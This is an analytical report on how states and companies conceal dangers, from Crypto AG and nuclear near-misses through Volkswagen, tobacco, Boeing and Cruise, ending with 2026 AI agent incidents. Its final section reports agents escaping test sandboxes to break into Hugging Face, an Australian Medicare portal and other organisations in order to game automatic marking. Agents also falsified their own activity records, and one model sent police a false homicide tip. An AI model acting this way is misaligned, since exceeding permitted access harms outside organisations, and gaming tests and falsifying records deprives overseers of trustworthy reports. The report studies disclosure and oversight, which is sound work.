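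The machines scrambled each message with a long stream of characters that looked random. American codebreakers had designed the stream, and in most customers' machines it repeated often enough for their computers to find the pattern, which could cut the work from months to seconds. The company sold secure versions to friendly governments. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* describes this from a classified CIA history that reporters obtained and made public in February 2020, almost 50 years after the purchase.

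The motive was plainly security, and the results were impressive. The Americans read Iranian messages during the 1979 hostage crisis and passed Argentine military secrets to Britain during the Falklands War. At times in the 1980s, the machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the National Security Agency decoded. Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the agency, said he had no qualms.

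It is debatable whether the CIA owed the truth to hostile governments, which spy on others too, but the United States also targeted its NATO allies Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy. Most of the company's employees were also unaware that its machines were rigged, including a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992.

Customers could not easily tell whether a machine was secure, so many seem to have relied on the company's reputation and Swiss address. The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had Western ties and never bought from it, which left them better protected than Spain, which trusted it.

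Swiss intelligence officers had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, and used this knowledge to gather information themselves, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*. They did not tell their own government, and ministers found out only in late 2019, as The Local (2020) reported. A parliamentary committee concluded that the government still bore some responsibility for letting the company export weak encryption machines for years.

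### Failures that do not reach the top

The Swiss ministers did not know what their intelligence service knew, and the South Korean ministry may have known just as little about its scientists. Scott Sagan, the political scientist who later co-wrote the guide to insider threats, explained in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) why leaders of military organisations often hear too little about failures.

Sagan studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, several of them from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night during the crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. The alarm set off the wrong signal at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters until an officer stopped them. Three days later, radar operators mistakenly reported a missile on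 its way from Cuba to Florida. A test tape simulating an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators had confused the two.

People close to a mistake may lose a promotion over it, so they have a reason to play it down, as do their commanders when they report to the next level. Near-accidents are especially easy to present as successes. An officer did stop the planes in Wisconsin, so his superiors could truthfully say that the safeguards had worked. Only an unusually self-critical commander would write that a faulty alarm nearly sent nuclear weapons into the air. Secrecy keeps the story from other units that could learn from it and from outsiders who might ask awkward questions.

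Other researchers, who have studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, are more optimistic. Crews there work in constant danger but have few accidents, partly because good managers reward people for admitting mistakes. Sagan's nuclear commands may have had a harder task, because a false alarm is easier to hide than a bad landing on a carrier, which the whole deck sees.

If Sagan is right, a sincere statement from the head of an organisation is weak evidence that the organisation is safe. An investigator who questions the leader, even under oath, learns only what subordinates have chosen to pass on. To find out more, the investigator would have to speak to the guard and the pilots, or examine the alarm.

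### How the secrets came out

| Case | Time hidden | What mainly exposed it | The state's standing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 17 years after the treaty took effect | Defectors and the fall of the Soviet Union | Depositary of the treaty |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | About 10 years | Defeat in war | Treaty member with a clean inspection record |
| South Korean plutonium experiment | 22 years | Inspectors' samples | Treaty member in good standing |
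| Windscale inquiry report | 30 years | A rule that opened official papers after 30 years | Nuclear power and American ally |
| American plutonium injections | About 30 years | Journalists | Leading nuclear power |
| Crypto AG | Almost 50 years | A leak | Leading members of NATO |

Inspectors using their usual powers did much to expose only one of these secrets, the South Korean experiment, and more than six years passed between the first suspicious particles and an admission. The IAEA widened its inspections after the failure in Iraq. Outsiders learned the other secrets only after a war was lost, a state collapsed, a reporter persisted or a set date arrived, which was usually too late to prevent the harm.

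These delays may understate how long states can keep a secret, because historians can time only the secrets that have come out. Suppose states start keeping two secrets every year, one that will last 10 years and one that will last 50. After 60 years, outsiders will know of 50 of the short ones and only 10 of the long ones. The known secrets will have lasted about 17 years on average, although the true average is 30.

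### Why six cases cannot give a rate

The six cases show that more than one kind of state conceals things. A dictatorship hid a weapons programme from inspectors, as did a government that was a guardian of the treaty it was breaking, and elected governments in Britain and the United States hid things from their own voters. A regime therefore can't assume that a state with a good record is telling it everything, though we can't tell from these cases how often such a state lies.

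Nobody can calculate a rate of concealment without knowing how many concealments remain undiscovered. Six exposed cases imply about 12 in total if outsiders eventually expose half of all concealments, but about 300 if they expose one in 50. These six aren't a random sample even of the exposed cases, because historians remember them for being serious and well documented.

The American radiation files give a rare indication of how much a count of concealed events can miss. In late 1993 congressional auditors reported 13 occasions on which the government had deliberately released radiation into the environment. After federal agencies searched their files, the number rose to several hundred. If the true figure was 300, the auditors had found about 4 per cent of the releases. That percentage may not apply to other kinds of secrets. Most of these releases were tests of weapons or equipment, and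 officials may have kept many of them secret out of habit, since the committee found that information that started out secret often stayed secret.

Biological weapons programmes leave even fewer traces. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since the treaty took effect, but states that there were almost certainly others. In 1971, before the treaty took effect, ten people caught smallpox near the Aral Sea and three died, apparently because of a Soviet weapons test on an island. The outbreak did not become widely known until 2002, which suggests that later accidents could also have stayed hidden.

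Accusations are an unreliable guide to what governments have concealed. In the early 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of causing the Sverdlovsk outbreak and of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", to its allies in South-East Asia. The Soviet Union denied both charges. It was lying about Sverdlovsk, but the samples of yellow rain turned out to be jungle bee droppings, full of pollen. Meselson, who helped to prove the Sverdlovsk charge, had also done much to discredit the one about yellow rain.

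Estimating how often states conceal things also requires counting the times they told the truth, which get little attention. When inspectors find exactly what a government declared, newspapers rarely report it and few historians go back to check.

In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and had dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The government let IAEA inspectors visit the sites, read the production records and interview people who had worked on the programme. The inspectors compared how much enriched uranium the plants could have made with how much South Africa declared, and found no sign that it was holding any back. They could measure the uranium, but they could not check some of the programme's history because South African officials had already destroyed the bomb designs.

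South Africa had been an outcast under international sanctions, and a system that sorted states by reputation would have ranked it among the least trustworthy, but inspections supported its account of its uranium. The same government had also run a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, although it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. The public learned most of the details only in the late 1990s. De Klerk's honesty about the bombs did not mean that South Africa had nothing else to hide.

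## What have corporations concealed, and how common is it?

Nobody can estimate how often states conceal things, because nobody knows how many of their secrets are still hidden. Researchers could get around this problem for large American companies after one of the country's biggest auditors collapsed. Their estimate covers financial fraud, so it is only a starting point for thinking about safety.

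### What an auditor's collapse exposed

In 2001 the auditing firm Arthur Andersen checked the accounts of about a fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal late that year. The scandal also destroyed Andersen, and its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors were wary of taking on another company with fraudulent accounts, and journalists and investors were looking for such companies too, so Andersen's former clients came under much closer scrutiny than other companies did.

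Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this as a natural experiment. They wanted to know what share of companies commit fraud, but could observe only the share that commit it and get caught. The two are linked by a simple formula:

share committing fraud = share committing fraud and caught ÷ chance that a fraud is caught

To estimate the chance of being caught, they made two assumptions. The first was that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies before the collapse. The second was that the scrutiny afterwards exposed all of it. If both hold, the rate of exposed fraud among Andersen's former clients is the true rate for everybody, and:

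chance that a fraud is caught = share of other companies exposed ÷ share of Andersen's former clients exposed

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their published figures imply that auditors detected seven frauds among Andersen's former clients (2.0 per cent) and 14 among the others (0.6 per cent). Dividing the second rate by the first gives a detection rate of 0.29. The same calculation for companies that had to correct their published accounts for something worse than a clerical error gave 0.34. Combining the two gave their best estimate, 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which implies that about two frauds in three go undetected in normal times.

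Securities fraud means misleading investors through a false statement or an omission. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that figure by the detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10 per cent for all securities fraud, detected or not, with a confidence interval from 7 to 14 per cent.

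Despite what happened to Andersen, two comparisons by Dyck and colleagues support the first assumption, that its clients were no more likely than other companies to commit fraud. On eight measures of fraud for the years before the collapse, Andersen's clients never looked worse than other companies. In 2004–2006, when suspicion of the former clients had faded, there was no significant difference in how many companies in each group were caught. If Andersen's clients had in fact committed fraud one and a half times as often as others, the detection rate would be 0.5 and about 7 per cent of companies would be committing fraud in a given year.

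The second assumption is certainly too strong, because no amount of scrutiny exposes every fraud. About a quarter of the former clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If the scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of the frauds, the true detection rate would be about 0.27 and the yearly share of companies committing fraud about 13 per cent. Dyck and colleagues call their published estimate a lower bound because errors of this kind make it too low.

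The small number of cases is a bigger worry. If auditors had caught five of Andersen's former clients instead of seven, the detection rate for those frauds would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29. The 10 per cent figure also depends on applying a detection rate from accounting problems to a wider class of frauds. When Dyck and colleagues measured the rate for that wider class directly, they got 0.47, which would put the yearly share at 7.2 per cent. They prefer the lower detection rate because a new auditor is unlikely to discover, say, that a client has been fixing prices. That is reasonable, but the headline figure therefore depends partly on judgement. The yearly share seems to be somewhere between one large company in fourteen and one in seven.

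### From financial fraud to safety

Even the financial figure calls for caution. The companies settled out of court, so nobody proved that they meant to deceive, and Dyck and colleagues describe all the cases as alleged fraud. Most of the data also predate the full effect of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts, and the researchers could not say whether the law had reduced fraud.

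The detection rate is the part least likely to carry over to safety. When a large company's share price drops sharply, specialist lawyers search its reports for false statements because they can earn a great deal by suing. There may be no similar search for a concealed safety defect. But a defect that causes a plane crash brings in investigators who would never examine an accounting fraud. The detection rate for safety defects could therefore be well above or well below a third, depending on the kind of harm.

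The prevalence figure also counts companies that had nothing to conceal, and most companies have no grave danger to hide in a given year. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies conceal something serious in a year, but only 20 per cent have anything serious to conceal. Then half of the companies with something serious to conceal did so. This second rate matters for a safety regime, which relies on companies' reports mainly when the news is bad, but it can't be calculated from the fraud data.

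Still, the two kinds of concealment partly overlap. In an earlier set of securities cases assembled by Dyck and colleagues, 35 per cent involved a company that had failed to tell investors about some other breach of the law. Shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's, for example, sued because it had not told them that its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. A company that hides a product's dangers from its regulator will usually have to hide them from its investors too.

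The risk of concealment, like the risk of honest mistakes and leaks, grows with the number of companies a regime trusts. If five licensed companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of concealing something serious in a given year, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them did so that year.

No comparable estimate exists for safety, but court cases have documented in detail how some companies concealed dangers.

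### Cars that recognised the test

In the mid-2000s, Volkswagen engineers designing a diesel engine for the American market found that they could not meet the limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and still build a car that people would want to buy. So they wrote software that detected official emissions tests and kept emissions legal only while a test was running. On the road, emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit, according to ABC Radio's *Volkswagen Pleads Guilty, Pays $4.3 Billion in Fines* (2017).

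Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States and advertised them as "clean diesel". Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem almost by chance. They drove a few diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, for an environmental group that expected American diesels to do well, and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen then gave regulators false explanations for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, when regulators were threatening not to approve its next models.

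In March 2017 Volkswagen's general counsel told a court in Detroit that the company was pleading guilty "because it is guilty on all three counts", Fortune (2017) reported. The charges were conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. The penalties were a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. An earlier civil settlement had cost about $15 billion. These sums would have bankrupted many companies, but Volkswagen had $33 billion in cash, according to the Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017). Prosecutors also charged seven employees, and a monitor was to oversee the company for three years.

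An emissions test is meant to check a car without relying on trust in the carmaker. It failed because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would involve, and the cars could detect when they were being tested. The researchers had much less authority than the regulators, but they succeeded because they measured the cars' emissions in conditions the cars didn't detect as a test.

### Fifty years of organised doubt

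Tobacco companies had a harder secret to keep, because scientists outside the industry could find out that smoking kills people. In the early 1950s, studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer began to reach the public. In December 1953, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York with a public relations firm. A few weeks later, they published a statement in hundreds of newspapers saying there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. They also promised to pay for research and to cooperate with public health officials.

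The promise gave the companies a reason to keep saying that the question was open. They funded scientists through a body that presented itself as independent, and they called for more research whenever new evidence appeared. A Brown & Williamson executive described the strategy in a 1969 memo, writing "Doubt is our product". The companies had much less doubt in private. In 1963, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

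In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a civil case that the cigarette companies had broken the racketeering law. She found that for about half a century they had deceived the public about the diseases smoking causes, about nicotine, and about "light" cigarettes. She found that they had marketed light cigarettes as less harmful while knowing that smokers would inhale more deeply to make up for the reduced nicotine. She also found that they had destroyed documents and hidden research from the courts.

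Much of Judge Kessler's evidence came from the companies' own files. A paralegal who had worked on Brown & Williamson's documents copied thousands of pages, which reached journalists and researchers in 1994. Lawsuits by American states then forced the industry to hand over millions more pages. In the federal case, the government had asked for $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law did not allow this. Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, and they fought over the wording until 2017. In the state cases, by contrast, the companies agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

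People have compared the oil company Exxon to the tobacco industry, though the evidence about Exxon is more contested. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes judged that 63 to 83 per cent of the global warming projections Exxon's own scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 had accurately predicted later warming. On average, the scientists expected about 0.2 degrees Celsius per decade, which is close to what happened. Over part of the same period, the company's executives and advertisements stressed how uncertain the science was and questioned climate models. ExxonMobil replied that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and pointed to a New York judge who in 2019 rejected a claim that it had misled investors about the costs of climate rules. That case concerned how the company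 accounted for future regulation, so it did not settle whether its advertisements had misled the public. Exxon's scientists published much of their work in journals, so the complaint is less that the company kept its findings secret than that it told the public something different from what its scientists had found.

### What Boeing's pilots left out

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and later extended it to low speeds. A group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had to decide how much extra training pilots of older 737s would need. Boeing wanted to avoid training in a full flight simulator, which would make the aircraft more expensive to introduce.

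In November 2016 one of Boeing's senior technical pilots discovered in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His earlier statement was therefore a mistake, and the concealment came afterwards, when neither he nor his colleague corrected it. As a result, according to a statement on the criminal charge quoted by the aviation blog The Gate, the FAA group deleted all mention of MCAS from its final report in July 2017, so airline manuals and training materials left it out too.

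A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, and the crew could not regain control. Crash investigators exposed the system's role, and criminal investigators then found the Boeing pilots' messages.

In its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set pilot training. According to the agreement, other Boeing employees had disclosed the wider use of MCAS to the FAA staff who were judging whether the aircraft was safe to fly, but the training group had not been told. One of the two pilots was tried for fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing was using him as a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

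Under the agreement, Boeing paid a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, equal to its own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. It also agreed to pay $500 million to the victims' families and $1.77 billion to airlines, including sums it had already paid them. Prosecutors gave Boeing no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not come forward on its own, and they noted that it had frustrated their investigation for the first six months. Yet they decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor, partly because the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it.

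In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because of how the department planned to choose a monitor.

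In May 2025, new officials at the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing. Under the *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing would pay a further $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and spend at least $455 million on safety, quality and compliance. It would also hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said he had no authority to refuse, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

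Some of the families appealed and lost. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the department had not violated their rights and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The dismissal therefore stands, but the department can bring the charge again if it decides that Boeing has breached the 2025 agreement. Civil claims have continued separately, and a Chicago jury awarded nearly $50 million to the family of one 24-year-old victim (Democracy Now!, *Meet Nadia Milleron*).

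### A collision report with a gap

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres, because its software had not recognised that she was underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. But the written report that Cruise sent to the national road safety regulator that day left it out, and a video that Cruise showed to journalists ended before it happened. Cruise staff also played a longer video in meetings with officials, where internet problems sometimes interrupted the picture. The staff did not point out the dragging, and expected officials to see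 it in the video.

California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the collision. The law firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive officials in those meetings. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine and entered a three-year agreement under which prosecutors would drop the charge if it complied with the terms. The road safety regulator had already fined it $1.5 million.

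Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. The company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. An honest report of the dragging might also have led to a suspension, but the false report meant Cruise had to defend its honesty as well as its software.

### When concealment becomes likely

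These cases come from very different industries, but the companies faced some of the same conditions. The most obvious is that the truth would have been expensive. A company that thinks only about money will conceal a danger when:

cost of telling the truth > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

If the chance of exposure is one in three, as for financial fraud, exposure has to cost more than three times as much as honesty for honesty to be cheaper. A fine that only takes back what the company gained, as Boeing's first one did, is well below that. But by this estimate, concealment was still a bad financial choice for Boeing. Its whole settlement in 2021 came to about $2.5 billion, and a one-in-three chance of paying that much is an expected cost of about $840 million, more than three times what the simulator training would have cost.

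Somebody might still take such a bet for at least two reasons. Most of the settlement was compensation arising from the crashes, and the people who kept quiet in 2016 probably didn't expect any crashes. They also would not have paid the settlement themselves. Dyck and colleagues similarly argue that managers who own only a small part of a company may commit financial fraud for their own benefit even when the expected cost to the company is larger than the gain.

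In each of the safety cases, officials also depended on the company for information. The FAA's training group learned about MCAS mainly from Boeing's pilots, and Cruise wrote the first official account of its own collision. This dependence makes concealment easy, because a company only has to leave something out. It also makes concealment hard to distinguish from carelessness. Cruise's incomplete report looked much like one written by somebody who had not yet watched the whole video.

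A checker who depends on the company may not look very hard. Andersen's collapse gives some idea of how much this can matter, since its clients had been paying it to audit them. Once they had new auditors with a strong reason to be suspicious, the rate of exposed fraud was about three times as high as at other companies, though some of the increase came from journalists and investors, who were also looking harder. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that in ordinary times, employees, the media and industry regulators do more to uncover large frauds than auditors or the main financial regulator. A regulator can also come to depend on a company for its expertise. The FAA lets Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft, because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all.

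A secret seems to last longer when the harm appears slowly. Cruise's omission lasted about three weeks, and Boeing's lasted less than two years after the FAA published its report. Volkswagen's cheating went on for years, and the tobacco companies kept up their campaign for about half a century. When a pedestrian ends up under a car or an aircraft crashes, the victims are identifiable and the cause is obvious. Nobody can tell which cases of asthma came from Volkswagen's exhausts, and a smoker may fall ill 30 years after the first cigarette, when the executives who played down the danger have usually retired.

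The comparison is suggestive, but four exposed cases can't establish it, just as the six government cases couldn't give a rate. Many other companies have probably faced the same conditions and told the truth. Drug companies report side effects of their own products, and carmakers start most recalls in the United States without the regulator's influence.

### Why many companies report

The law is one reason, because a company that stays silent about a known defect may face much larger damages when somebody gets hurt, and American sentencing rules allow lower fines for companies that confess early. Boeing's case shows how large the reduction can be. The judge's starting point for a fine is the company's gain, multiplied by a factor that depends on its conduct. Boeing's factor was between 1 and 2, after a small reduction for cooperating and accepting responsibility. If Boeing had reported the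 deception promptly, before any investigation, and cooperated fully, the factor would have been between 0.4 and 0.8, and the lowest possible fine would have dropped from $243.6 million to about $97 million.

A company that expects to be caught would therefore save nearly $150 million by confessing, but one that expects to keep its secret would gain nothing by paying $97 million. Rewards for confession work best where detection is already likely. They work least well for slow, hidden harms, even though regulators need confessions most in those cases.

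Reputation can be a stronger incentive than fines. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that a company loses about 25 per cent of its market value when its fraud is exposed, almost entirely because customers, suppliers and investors trust it less. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $25 billion, several times what Volkswagen paid in its plea agreement. They also use an estimate that undetected fraud loses a company about 11 per cent of its value, since keeping a secret costs money too. The Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for 20 years, partly by making bad acquisitions that cost it a further $300 million.

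But a bad reputation hurts a company only if customers know what it did and can go elsewhere. Airlines could not easily switch from Boeing, because only one other company makes comparable large aircraft and its order books were full for years. Most of the people harmed by Volkswagen's exhaust fumes were not its customers. A larger loss from exposure also gives a company that has already deceived people more reason not to confess, so the threat to its reputation is better at discouraging it from starting a deception than at getting it to end a long one.

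Professional duty acts on individuals and does not depend on the company's calculation. Engineers and doctors can lose a licence for hiding a danger, and many would be ashamed to hide one even if they faced no penalty. Some Boeing employees told the FAA about the expanded role of MCAS, perhaps seeing this as an ordinary part of their work, while their colleagues were misleading another part of the agency. Their honesty did not prevent the crashes, because the people they told were not deciding how to train the pilots.

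## Have AI developers disclosed what others needed to know?

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe safety as central to their purpose, so we might expect them to report bad news more readily than Volkswagen or the tobacco companies did. Several incidents in 2026 tested that expectation. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, got into other organisations' computers, and the developers had to decide whom to tell and when.

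A developer in this position can tell the people affected promptly, tell them late, wait until journalists have the story, or try to stop its staff from talking. Only the last is clearly meant to conceal something. When a company reports an incident late, we can't tell from the dates whether it was slow or secretive.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. But some of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents stuck on them began exchanging messages. They got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

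OpenAI published a timeline of the incident in a technical report on 26 August. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, still unaware of its own part, asked Hugging Face as a customer whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, and by 20 July investigators had connected that activity to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

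Once OpenAI knew, then, it reported promptly. This did little to protect Hugging Face, which had already found and stopped the attack by itself.

Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. Around 26 May, one team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, an alert led responders to similar behaviour in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, investigators took a piece of shared software offline after finding that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

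OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time how significant the message board was. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This resembles what Sagan found in the American nuclear forces, where people close to a problem saw part of it and their superiors heard too little.

It isn't obvious whom OpenAI should have warned in June, when the trouble seemed to be inside its own network. But on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI disclosed this in its August report and found no evidence linking it to the later attack. If anyone at OpenAI recognised the credential use at the time, the company should have warned Hugging Face then.

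The first public account was also partly wrong. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been looking for the answers to their test. Outside investigators later found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked and how to fool it. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, and a week later it added that agents had also used accounts on four other services. Requiring companies to report within a day means accepting that the first report will contain mistakes.

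### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

The second OpenAI case looks worse. An agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and copied non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed. The agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

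OpenAI therefore sent its warning 83 days after the breach. It does not seem to have known about the breach for the first 54 days, which is a failure of monitoring, but it did know for the remaining 29. California allows developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", although access to health statistics may well not count as one.

The Australian government was slow too. Nobody at Services Australia looked at the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

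OpenAI took a day to tell Hugging Face and about four weeks to tell Australia. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia knew that anything had happened. This pattern would fit a company that spoke up only when it expected exposure, but it would also fit one that was checking many leads from a huge search and gave a minor one low priority. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did call the hack minor, though he also called it unacceptable.

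OpenAI had chances to disclose the breach sooner. When it published its long report on Hugging Face on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare portal for two weeks. HeadTopics also notes that Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. We don't know whether Altman had heard about the breach by then, or what the two men discussed. We would need evidence that somebody at OpenAI decided not to tell Australia before calling this concealment, and the tabled papers come from the Australian side.

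OpenAI apologised in September. At a parliamentary hearing the next month, it admitted that its initial responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. He said this enabled OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is a large improvement, though OpenAI was under much closer scrutiny by then.

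### Other developers

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real organisations, three in all, during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Whom it told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
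| OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia on 10 September |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July |

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. The timing suggests that Anthropic found its earlier break-ins in much the same way, by checking past records after OpenAI's disclosure. If so, the disclosure did some good beyond Hugging Face by prompting another company to look. It also means that Anthropic's models had broken into other people's computers for up to three months without anyone at the company publicly raising the alarm.

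More incidents followed in October, when Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

Meta and Google have also had agents reach outside systems. Google confirmed its incident only after a newspaper had reported it. Confirming it was better than denying it, but gives outsiders little reason to credit the company with candour, because they can't tell whether Google would have announced the incident without the newspaper's report.

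### Investigators on OpenAI's premises

Unusually, OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent six days at OpenAI. They read through more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

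The agents wrongly believed that the marking system would read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained small passages that an agent had successfully falsified. Developers normally reconstruct incidents from such records, so if agents get better at altering them, an honest company could unknowingly publish a false account.

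METR disclosed the terms of its investigation. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could cover, could redact anything that was not public, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material and described these agents as often unreliable.

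The findings still deserve to be taken seriously. METR stated that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. When the investigators complained that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. They also published some findings that were unflattering to OpenAI.

But their remit was to study how the agents behaved, not to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing another attack. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not check it. This left OpenAI to say what its staff knew in May and June, which matters most for judging the company's candour.

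METR also admitted to a conflict of interest that any invited investigator would face. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They wrote that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Company auditors face a similar conflict, but METR was not earning a fee.

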